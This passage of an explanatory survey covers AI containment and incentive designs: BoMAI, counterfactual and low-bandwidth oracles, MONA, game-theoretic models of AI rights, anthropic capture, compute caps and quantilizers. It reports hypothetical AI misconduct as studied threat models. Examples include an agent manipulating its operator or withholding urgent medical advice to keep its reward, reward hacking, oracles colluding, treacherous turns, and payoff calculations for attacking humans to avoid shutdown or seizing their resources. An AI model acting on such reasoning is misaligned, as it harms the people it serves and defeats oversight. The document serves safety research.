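The Human-Level Intelligence Theorem is about how well BoMAI performs. BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, and learns from what happens. The probability of a handover is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it, up to a maximum of 1. Since BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, and the researchers prove that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite. For example, a handover probability of 1/*i* in episode *i* would meet this condition, but a constant probability of 1 in 1,000 would not.

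Let *V*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) be the reward that BoMAI can really expect in episode *i*, and *V*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) the reward that the mentor could expect in its place. The theorem is:

lim inf<sub>*i*→∞</sub> [*V*<sub>B</sub>(*i*) − *V*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)] ≥ 0, with probability 1.

For any margin, such as 0.01, BoMAI will fall short of the mentor by more than that in only finitely many episodes. "Human-level" therefore means the level of this mentor. The researchers expect BoMAI to become vastly superhuman, since it would learn everything it could from its observations, but they call this speculation.

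The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are both among BoMAI's initial candidates (the Prior Support Assumption). Including every computable candidate would satisfy this assumption if the world is computable, possibly with some randomness. But BoMAI would then be hopelessly impractical, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

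The Eventual Benignity Theorem is about safety. A world-model is benign if its reward corresponds to some feature of the real world that this episode's actions cannot influence by way of events outside the room. The number the operator enters is such a feature, and the later contents of the memory cell are not. If *M<sub>i</sub>* is BoMAI's most probable model at the start of episode *i*, the theorem is:

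lim<sub>β→0</sub> *P*[there is an *i*₀ such that *M<sub>i</sub>* is benign for every *i* > *i*₀] = 1.

So the designers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI will eventually use only benign models, provided they choose a small enough β. This theorem needs a second assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption. It holds that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The proof then has four steps:

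1. With probability 1, BoMAI's preferred model eventually predicts the results of its own behavior almost perfectly.
2. If β is small enough, the preferred model probably ends up using no more memory than the true one.
3. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more memory than that.
4. Therefore the preferred model is eventually benign.

The second step shows how small β might have to be. Suppose that, before the memory penalty, the prior gives the true model's program a share of one in a million. Under the 2019 formula, the true model then outweighs all the models with more memory combined by a factor of about 10⁻⁶ × (1 − β)/β. With β at 0.5, the larger models start with about a million times the true model's weight, and the proof guarantees nothing. To keep the probability of permanent trouble from them below 1 in 1,000, β would have to be about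 one in a billion. Each extra memory cell would then reduce a model's prior weight by a factor of a billion, so BoMAI would need an enormous amount of evidence before it adopted any detailed model of the world. A program that simulates the real world would presumably have a share far below one in a million, and nobody knows what it is.

The Space Requirements Assumption is plausible, since modeling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modeling the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers compared ten simulated environments from OpenAI Gym, a set of test tasks for learning agents, using the width of a successful agent's neural network as a proxy for memory. Widths ranged from 8 in an environment with three variables to 1,600 in one with 24. But another environment with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, so the number of variables is at best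 a rough guide to memory requirements. The researchers do not claim to settle the matter. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The theorem holds only in the limit, so it does not guarantee safety in any particular episode. It gives no bound on *i*₀, and the operators could not tell whether they had reached it. An agent that was dangerous for its first billion episodes and harmless afterwards would satisfy the theorem, even though a single disaster could prevent any later episodes. Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the episodes before *i*₀. They expect BoMAI to learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. The mentor could teach it this on purpose. The argument is reasonable for plans that require the door to open during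 the episode, but it is weaker for the belief about the memory cell, because a plan to alter the cell could take effect after the episode had ended normally.

### The objections that Cohen paid for

Before the paper was published, Cohen invited criticism on the Alignment Forum in a 2019 post now titled *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He awarded eight prizes worth $365 in total, and some of the objections led to changes in the design.

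Wei Dai objected to Cohen's use of "benign" for the agent as a whole, because BoMAI would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. He also imagined an operator describing symptoms and asking whether they needed emergency treatment. Even if the right answer was yes, BoMAI would say no, because an operator who left for the hospital would end the episode. Cohen accepted that BoMAI can be relied on only for tasks that the operator can reward without leaving, and he replaced "benign" with "unambitious" as the term for the agent.

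Manipulating the operator could also have effects outside the room. Wei Dai won another prize for suggesting that BoMAI might persuade the operator of a worldview that the operator later spread, doing humanity lasting harm. Cohen thought that unlikely, because BoMAI would not be selecting the worldview for its effects outside. If operators did come out hypnotized, he would change the setup, for instance by adding a second operator who watched the first and could only end the episode. Wei Dai replied that each repaired version would be another chance for disaster. If each had a 1 percent chance of finding a catastrophic form of persuasion, the chance that at least one of 50 versions would find one is about 39 percent. Neither persuaded the other, and the theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it covers only what BoMAI has reason to seek outside.

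The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for an objection about the candidate world-models. Some of them are programs that simulate a universe, and intelligent aliens could evolve in one. If the aliens discovered that their universe's output serves as another agent's predictions, they could predict the operator accurately until BoMAI adopted their program as its model, and then make a false prediction that leads BoMAI to do something harmful. Cohen answered that a program which simulates aliens using a good prediction method must be slower than a program which just uses the method. The first version of BoMAI penalized slow models, so it should favor the program without the aliens. Wei Dai replied that the aliens' program might still be shorter, because a simple universe may be easier to describe than a good method for predicting a person.

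Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed that the penalty for slowness hardly worked anyway, because it applied to the time a model took to run but not to the time needed to construct it. A program could therefore work out its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and store them in a table with almost no penalty. Christiano estimated that the penalty would have no effect until the number of episodes exceeded the longest running time of any halting program about a trillion bits long, a number too large for any computer to calculate. Cohen conceded the point and estimated about a one in five chance that schemers like Wei Dai's aliens would dominate at some stage.

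He first changed the prior so that it depended on the number of states in each Turing machine. In the published version he replaced this with the penalty for memory use, which also let him drop an antechamber for giving the operator amnesia. The new prior does not clearly rule out the aliens, because the penalty doesn't apply to computation between episodes, when a program could simulate their universe. The theorem does imply that they can mislead BoMAI only finitely often, because each false prediction lowers their program's weight. A commenter had made the same point about the first version, but added that the argument assumes nothing irreversible happens along the way.

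David Krueger's objection bears on the assumption about memory. To predict what the operator will type, a world-model has to predict what the operator is thinking, and the operator may well be thinking about the future outside the room. The model might then reuse that calculation to predict the outside world, with little or no extra time or memory. Cohen replied that the reuse would never be perfect, because events outside depend on far more than one person can imagine. He was defending an earlier assumption about computing time, but the published assumption faces the same difficulty. In principle, the proof works if accurate models of the wrong kind need even one extra cell of memory, but it fails if some of them need none.

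Other commenters doubted that the box was secure. One argued that BoMAI's safety comes from having an easy way to cheat. As long as it can manipulate the operator, it will not try anything harder, but if the operator is difficult to manipulate, some unknown physical route out of the room may become the easier option. Cohen disagreed, saying that the safety comes from BoMAI having no goals outside the box, but he agreed that this holds only if the box is secure. His proof that the box is secure assumes that information can travel only by means known to physics. He thought this very likely true, but his critic did not want to rely on knowing more physics than a superintelligence.

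Christiano also questioned whether BoMAI would be worth having, since its answers look good to the operator but may not be good. Anyone who relied on it would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues responded with two variants. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores the agent by how well the operator predicts real events after talking to it. If the operator gives an event a probability *c*, the score is log *c* if the event happens and log(1 − *c*) if it does not. Moving the operator from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score from −0.69 to −0.11 if the event happens, but lowers it to −2.30 if it does not. The agent plans as if its words could not affect which events occur, so it has no reason to make the operator's predictions come true.

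### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had used a similar idea in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They proposed two designs that would give an oracle no reason to manipulate people through the content of its answers. Both restrict what the oracle is rewarded for, and neither requires keeping people in the room.

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random event decides whether a machine erases the answer before anyone has seen it. If so, the machine later compares the stored answer with what actually happened and issues a reward for accuracy. If people do read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever happens. The oracle's expected reward is therefore

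*P*(erasure) × (expected accuracy if nobody reads the answer),

and no effect that the answer has on its readers can increase it.

Suppose investors ask an oracle for next month's price of a share. If they hear nothing, the price will be 110. If they hear "110", they will buy, and the price will rise to 120. If they hear "60", they will panic, and the price will fall to 60. The oracle's accuracy score is 1 minus a hundredth of its error. People always read an ordinary oracle's answers, so it scores 0.9 for "110" and 1 for "60", and does best by causing a crash. A counterfactual oracle is scored only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it. If the chance of erasure is 1 percent, its expected score is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for "110" and 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 for "60", so it answers "110".

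The investors in the example receive a correct forecast for a world in which they never received it, but in their own world the price goes to 120. The design suits questions where reading the answer makes little difference to the outcome, or where people want to know what would happen if they did nothing. The machine must also be able to check the answer without the oracle's help, which rules out asking for the best way to prevent a war. Learning is also slow, because with an erasure rate of 1 percent, only one answer in 100 produces feedback.

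The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people have written and checked in advance, so it cannot compose a manipulative message. It receives its reward at the end of a short episode, according to how well the chosen answer worked. Limiting its messages would not be enough if it also valued rewards from later episodes. Suppose a laboratory asks which of two compounds to test. Compound A has a 60 percent chance of working and compound B has a 50 percent chance, but testing B uses equipment that would let the oracle control the results of the next nine tests. An oracle that counted all ten rewards would expect a total of 6 from always choosing A and 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 from starting with B. An oracle that counts only the current reward compares 0.6 with 0.5 and chooses A.

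The people who write the list must check that every entry is safe to act on, and they can only get answers they have already thought of. This oracle is therefore much more useful for choosing between plans than for inventing them.

Armstrong later conceded a more serious failure in *Breaking Oracles*, a 2019 forum post, which argued that several oracles could defeat both designs by cooperating. Two counterfactual oracles might each use their answers to help the other get its reward, since one oracle's answer may be read while the other's is erased. A group of low-bandwidth oracles might together convey a message that none could send alone. Each oracle's reward rule removes the motive to manipulate people for its own direct benefit, but it does not rule out a bargain with another oracle. BoMAI's theorem does not address cooperation either, because it concerns one agent in one room.

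### Myopia in systems that learn

BoMAI is myopic by definition because its planning formula adds up only the rewards of one episode. A neural network has no such formula that anyone can read, so its designers can only train it on short-term rewards and hope that it doesn't learn to pursue anything else.

David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested that hope in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a simple environment where an agent could accept a little less reward now to get more later. Agents trained only on their immediate reward should have refused. But when an outer training process repeatedly copied the agents that had done best over a longer period, some of the agents learned to make this trade, because the outer process selected for long-term reward. This matters for BoMAI's successors because developers routinely tune, compare and discard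 systems by their long-run results. Regularly moving agents between copies of the environment reduced the effect, since an agent that gave up reward was then less likely to be the one that benefited later.

A more recent method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), brings myopia closer to current practice. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2025. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an early step if it leads to a high reward later, even if no person understands why it worked. MONA instead trains the agent on each step's immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be, so only the overseer has to look ahead.

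Suppose a system can begin a task with a sensible plan that leads to a final reward of 0.7, or with a strange one that exploits a fault in the scoring and leads to a reward of 1. The overseer rates the sensible plan at 0.8 and the strange one at 0.2. Ordinary training favors the strange plan because it leads to the higher final reward. MONA doesn't count the final reward toward the first step, so it favors the sensible plan, which the overseer rated higher.

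Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small settings: writing code, reviewing loan applications and moving blocks in a simulated grid. Ordinary training produced systems that exploited the reward over several steps, and MONA largely prevented this. MONA does not stop cheating within a single step. It also excludes good plans whose value the overseer fails to recognize, which are the plans people would most want from a system smarter than themselves.

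MONA needs no sealed room and runs on ordinary hardware, but it has no theorems like BoMAI's. It changes which behavior training rewards, and nobody has proved that a network trained this way will lack long-term goals. Commercial incentives also favor longer horizons. Developers want agents that can complete projects lasting hours or days, and they usually train them by rewarding the finished result, which gives the agent a reason at every early step to influence what happens later.

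## Do trade with equals or doubts about being simulated restrain a stronger agent?

An agent that can seize its own reward may still hold back if it gains more from cooperating with other agents than from exploiting them, or if it suspects that someone more powerful is watching. Bostrom called these incentive methods social integration and anthropic capture. Researchers have modeled social integration with game theory, but they have discussed anthropic capture almost entirely in words.

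The economist Robin Hanson makes a strong case for social integration. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 13*, he thinks it matters less whether AIs have the right values than whether they keep the peace among themselves through the institutions people use. He argues that people trust their neighbors because of those institutions, not because they are sure their neighbors share their values.

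### Why each side attacks first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), first circulated in 2024, models the relationship between humans and AIs as a game. The AIs have goals that people do not share, can reason strategically, and have "moderate" power, which gives them some chance of defeating humanity but no guarantee. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete it, and the AI owns nothing.

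Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as a human attack. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Mutual attack is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides would get three times as much if they ignored each other, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

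The payoffs are illustrative, but the result depends on how they rank. If a side that ignored an attack got 1,500 instead of 0, attacking would no longer be the best reply to an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce other games, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with legal penalties does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be shut down might help, but only for some payoffs. In one version of the game, humans exploit an AI that has this right, and it obeys. The AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 and humans need more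 than 3,000, so no division satisfies both.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time, but a contract not to go to war would be useless because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

In the model, each bargain is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep trading until one attacks, which ends the game. After 1,667 bargains, each side has 5,001, more than it could get from any attack. Trading is therefore the AI's best reply to humans who trade.

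Salib and Goldstein point out that the game now has two equilibria, because attacking is still the AI's best reply to humans who attack. If the AI thinks humans are equally likely to attack or trade, attacking has an expected payoff of 3,000. Trade has to be worth more than 6,000 to beat that, which takes over 2,000 bargains. They suggest granting the rights early, before AIs become dangerous, as a costly and therefore believable signal that humans intend to trade.

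The model does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more bargains were needed, but this is true only for a very patient agent. If each bargain is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*). Trading is better than attacking only if this exceeds 5,000, which requires *d* to be above 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so the AI does better to attack.

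In the model, an agent also gains nothing by trading before it attacks. In the article's three-round example, cooperation yields 4 points a round, or 12 in total, while a one-sided attacker ends with 10 whichever round it attacks in. If it could keep the 8 points from the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. That would be Bostrom's treacherous turn, and the prospect of it would give the other side a reason to attack sooner. Salib and Goldstein note that their cooperative equilibrium requires a game with no predetermined number of rounds.

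They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less conflict between the two groups today. This somewhat supports the general idea, but neither group was vastly more capable than the other.

### When the AI expects to win

Another example in the article shows what happens as the AI grows stronger. A war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance, each expects 40 percent. Other odds give:

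| AI's chance of winning | AI's expected share from war | Humans' expected share from war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 75% | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 4% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% |

War destroys a fifth of all resources, so an AI that receives half of them in peacetime does better by keeping the peace only if its chance of winning is below 62.5 percent. If its chance is higher, humans have to offer it more. Because of the loss from war, some peaceful division is always better for both sides, but the humans' share can shrink to almost nothing. If war would destroy nothing and the AI were certain to win, it would have no reason to accept less than everything.

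Under the table's payoffs, humans also have a reason to strike early, because they expect 40 percent from a war at even odds but only 4 percent once the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this problem because it makes both sides richer. Trade avoids it only if growth makes up for the humans' shrinking share. For example, 4 percent of an economy ten times as large is worth as much as 40 percent of today's.

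A larger difficulty is that the gains from trade in their model grow without limit while the prize for an attack stays at 5,000, even though a victorious AI could also go on producing. An AI might earn 3 a round by trading with humans and 4 a round alone with their resources. Ignoring losses from the war, a patient AI would then do better to attack if its chance of winning exceeded 75 percent, however many rounds of trade lay ahead. If it would earn only 2 a round alone, it would have no reason to attack even if victory were certain. The result therefore depends on whether the AI gains more from trading with humans than from using their resources itself.

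Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, examines a different motive, avoiding shutdown. An agent earns 1 point per step, faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each step, and values each step at 99 percent of the one before. Remaining under human control is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points. Taking over forgoes the first step's point but secures all the later ones, which are worth 99 points in total. The agent therefore gains by taking over if its other losses from doing so are less than about 49 points.

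Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, and a takeover had no other downside, attempting one would be better than cooperating once its chance of success exceeded about 51 percent. If humans never shut the agent down, cooperation would be worth 100 and the agent would have no reason to take over. This supports the idea that secure rights can remove one motive for conflict. But the agent in this model gets the same payoff with or without humans, so it has nothing to gain from taking their resources.

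### What humans can still offer

Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep trade between AIs and people worthwhile even if the AIs are better at everything. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for its search.

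Trade can restrain a stronger AI only if the AI is short of something that people do not also need. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They add that a more capable AI might end the shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an online essay, objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that comparative advantage did not save horses from slaughter when cars arrived, and that people's labor may be worth less to a stronger party than the land they live on. A commenter on another post, *AI alignment through comparative advantage*, imagines an island with just enough food for two castaways. Two humans would gain by cooperating. But if one castaway is an alien that can copy itself, it gains by killing the human once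 it is the more productive of the two, because a second copy would make better use of the food. Both objections apply to an AI that can copy itself and needs resources that people are using, though neither was aimed at Salib and Goldstein.

In a forum discussion also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author of the article replied that a key question was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. The reply identifies the right condition but gives no reason to expect humans to keep such an advantage.

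Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when an AI that does not care about people gains from leaving them resources. Humans and the AI divide a fixed stock, and the AI can produce a fraction θ of its full output without human help. The AI gains from leaving people a share *x* only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need a quarter of the stock to be as well off as before AI. Provided a quarter is also enough to sustain the work the AI depends on, a bargain can leave both sides better off only if θ is below 0.75.

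An AI that needs no help has a θ of 1. It would prefer such a bargain to conflict only if humans could make it lose more than a quarter of its full output in a conflict. That becomes harder as the AI grows more capable, because damage equal to 30 percent of its output today would be only 3 percent if it produced ten times as much. Mohseni assumes that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable, but acknowledges that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. If the assumption is correct, a peaceful bargain acceptable to both sides could leave people worse off.

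Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that had nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them. They add that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful AI used its wealth to reach that position before attacking. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight. They also suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI tried to take over. This could deter an AI that needs the chips, unless it could disable the system first.

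*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic about superintelligence. It proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. It expects the AI to stay loyal because rights would also protect AIs from one another. That protection gives AIs of similar strength a reason to want a legal order, but they could maintain one that excludes people.

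### A belief in place of a barrier

Anthropic capture relies on an AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation, so it does not require a balance of power. Bostrom thought the method might restrain even an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. It could work even if no simulators existed.

The idea draws on *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimated how much computing power an advanced civilization could have, counting only mechanisms that scientists already understand. Such a civilization might run a great many simulated minds. If an AI believes that there are 99 simulated agents in its situation for every unsimulated one, and that it is equally likely to be any of them, its credence that it is simulated is 0.99.

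Nobody appears to have published a full formal model of anthropic capture, but a single inequality captures the basic argument. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is simulated, *R* what it gains by cooperating if it is, and *G* what it gains by seizing power if it is not. It cooperates if

*sR* > (1 − *s*)*G*.

At *s* = 0.5, *R* only has to exceed *G*. At *s* = 0.01, it has to exceed 99 times *G*.

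How demanding this condition is depends on the agent's goals. Suppose its utility cannot exceed 1, and in the unsimulated world it gets 0.9 by cooperating and 1 by seizing power, so *G* is 0.1. If simulators would give it 1 for cooperating and 0 otherwise, *R* is 1, and the agent cooperates whenever *s* is above about 9 percent. If *s* is 1 percent, it cooperates only if doing so in the unsimulated world would give it at least about 99 percent of its maximum utility. An agent that always wants more resources is much harder to restrain, because *G* could be the value of everything it could reach after taking over.

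Some agents would not respond to a simulated reward. If an agent wants to prevent disease in the unsimulated world, curing simulated patients achieves nothing, so *R* is 0 and the inequality fails for every *s* below 1. Simulators could still influence the agent by offering to prevent disease in their own world, but it would have to believe that they could and would.

Evidence can also weaken the restraint. If an agent starts with *s* at 0.5 and then observes something 1,000 times as likely in an unsimulated world, *R* has to exceed 1,000 times *G*. A perfect simulation would rule out such evidence, but one built cheaply might contain errors, and a superintelligence would be good at finding them. (Doubt about whether its present keepers are testing it is a separate matter, which bears on tripwires.)

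The simulators' wishes are just as uncertain. Let *a* be the probability that they reward cooperation and *b* the probability that they give the same reward for seizing power. The condition becomes

*s*(*a* − *b*)*R* > (1 − *s*)*G*.

If *a* equals *b*, the left side is zero and no reward is large enough to restrain the agent. Even if *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.5, the agent cooperates only if *R* is more than ten times *G*.

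An agent might reasonably think *a* is larger, since AI developers run simulated tests and want cooperative systems. But its simulators might instead be superintelligences that took power from their makers, and they might want something else. The keepers have no evidence to give the agent about this and cannot easily check what it believes.

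## Can limits on thinking power or knowledge be stated and kept?

People who cannot rely on an AI's goals or beliefs may still be able to make it less capable, which Bostrom called stunting. They can ration its computation, make it search less hard for the best plan, or withhold information from it. Each of these limits can be stated exactly in mathematics. But the danger depends on what the system can do, and people can only count things like operations and documents. No fixed rule converts those counts into a measure of the system's abilities.

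### Human-sized hardware

A limit on computation is the easiest to write down. The system may use at most *F* operations in training, or at most *f* operations a second and *m* bits of memory when it runs, and operators can measure all of these. (BoMAI's memory penalty is different, because it applies to the agent's hypotheses about the world and leaves the agent's own computing power unlimited.)

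*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposed limiting an AGI's thinking power or knowledge to the human level or below. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Artificial stupidity was already used in chatbots that make typing errors on purpose and in video games where the computer's soldiers miss their first shot to give the player a chance.

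"Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity" estimates that the brain stores at most about 10¹⁵ bits, counting one bit for each connection between neurons, and uses Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain's processing speed. At the paper's 2017 price of five cents a gigabyte, that much storage would cost about $6,250. (The paper gives $50,000, apparently because it counts bits as bytes.) Because storage is so cheap, the paper proposes a much tighter cap of around ten megabytes. It calls anything above ten gigabytes unsafe because the system could then hold roughly the whole text of Wikipedia.

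They also wanted the system to think slowly. Its short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term memory, and it would take a tenth of a second to process a complex image. Its decisions would follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology that the time people need to make a choice grows linearly with the choice's entropy. If the delay were proportional to entropy, choosing among 1,024 equally likely options (ten bits) would take ten times as long as choosing between two (one bit).

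A programmer could implement these limits, but they do not determine how intelligent the resulting system would be. A language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) is small by today's standards. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up almost 14 gigabytes, which exceeds the cap. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter shrinks it to about 3.5 gigabytes, which is within the cap, usually with only a modest loss of ability.

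Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that restricting operations is not enough, because the brain's methods may be far from optimal and a machine with fewer operations could still outthink a person. They add software limits, including a ban on self-modification and a set of human biases. One of these, the planning fallacy, is people's tendency to underestimate how long projects will take, and it is supposed to stop the system from planning a takeover. This part of the proposal is not formalized and is rather weak. People with the planning fallacy have carried out coups, and confirmation bias would strengthen a hostile belief as readily as a friendly one. They also argue that the system could not persuade anyone to change its code because it would be no smarter than a human, but humans often persuade each other to do things.

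The later survey *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) treats artificial stupidity as a safety paradigm of its own. The inventors of artificial stupidity claimed less for it, writing that a system so heavily constrained might not show general intelligence and that nobody could build a safe superintelligence from their design.

### Better algorithms under the same cap

A cap that is safe today may not be safe next year, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same hardware. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and related it to training computation:

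*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is the number of operations used to train it, and *b* represents the quality of its algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep *C* constant while *b* rises by that amount, *F* has to fall by a factor of *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6.

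With *F* held constant, *C* instead rises by about 0.3 a year. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so at that rate a developer limited to GPT-4's training budget would reach GPT-5's score in three and a half years. The uncertainty is large, mainly because the three Llama families give different values of *k*. Estimates of the factor by which the required computation falls each year range from 1 (no fall) to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

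Suppose a dangerous level of ability takes ten times as much training computation as the keepers allow. The margin disappears as follows:

| Yearly fall in the computation required | Time until the cap permits the dangerous level |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The keepers would have to continue lowering the cap and know in advance how fast to lower it. *The Closing Window* points out that limits on computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

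A serious counterargument is that new algorithms may help a system limited to little computing power less than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that both help more at larger scales. These are the switch from an older type of network to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Ho and colleagues assumed that the rate was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

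A cap could also slow the research that produces better algorithms, though perhaps not by much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap of eight high-end chips, or of the computation used to train GPT-2 in 2019, could have allowed half of them. So a compute cap provides extra time, probably more than the sixfold estimate implies, but nobody can say how much.

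Limiting speed alone does even less. A system running at one-hundredth of its normal speed needs 100 days for a day's thinking, but it reaches the same conclusions. A limit on the total number of steps is stronger. The time hierarchy theorem shows that for any reasonable limit on steps, there are problems that no program can solve within it but that some program can solve with a sufficiently larger limit. To apply this to stunting, someone would have to show that escaping from a box or seizing power is such a problem, and neither has a mathematical definition.

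### Choosing a good plan instead of the best

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a way to limit how hard a system searches. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction *q* of a trusted range of actions, whereas a maximizer always chooses the highest-scoring plan, which may exploit something the designers forgot to include in the score. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting actions by how likely a person would be to perform them.

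Let γ(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be its hidden cost, which is never negative. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to *q*. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to γ. The bound takes three steps:

1. Each action it keeps has probability γ(*a*)/*q*, and the others have probability 0.
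2. Its expected cost is therefore 1/*q* times the sum of γ(*a*) × *c*(*a*) over the actions it keeps.
3. Since no cost is negative, that sum is at most the sum over all actions, which is the expected cost under γ.

A quantilizer's expected cost is thus at most 1/*q* times the expected cost of drawing an action from the trusted distribution. If disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected cost is the probability of disaster. If the trusted distribution is human behavior and people would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most one time in ten thousand.

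The bound cannot be made tighter without further assumptions. If one of 1,000 equally likely plans is disastrous, the base risk is 0.1 percent. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans. If the disastrous plan is among them, the risk is 10 percent, or 100 times the base risk. A maximizer would be certain to choose the disastrous plan if it scored highest. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with the same guarantee.

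Unlike a hardware cap, this bound does not weaken as the system gets smarter, because the proof makes no assumption about how the system ranks the actions. The argument resembles the one for a short message from a boxed AI, with 1/*q* in place of the number of possible messages.

A simple relative of the quantilizer draws 100 actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best. The cost of the chosen action cannot exceed the total cost of all 100, so the expected cost is again at most 100 times the base cost. Developers already use this procedure, known as best-of-*n* sampling, to improve language models' answers, but the hard part is getting a trustworthy distribution. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a commenter at the research organization Forethought called how to train one an open problem.

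Whether a quantilizer counts as stunting depends on where the limit is applied. If outside software draws 100 actions from a trusted distribution and the AI only ranks them, the keepers have restricted what the AI can choose, which is capability control. If the AI itself follows the rule, it may be as intelligent as any maximizer but aim for less, which looks more like motivation selection. An agent that accepts a merely good result might still build a maximizer, because doing so is an effective way to get a good result. MIRI replied that a quantilizer avoids this problem if handing over to a maximizer is very unlikely under its trusted distribution.

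### Where the quantilizer's bound fails

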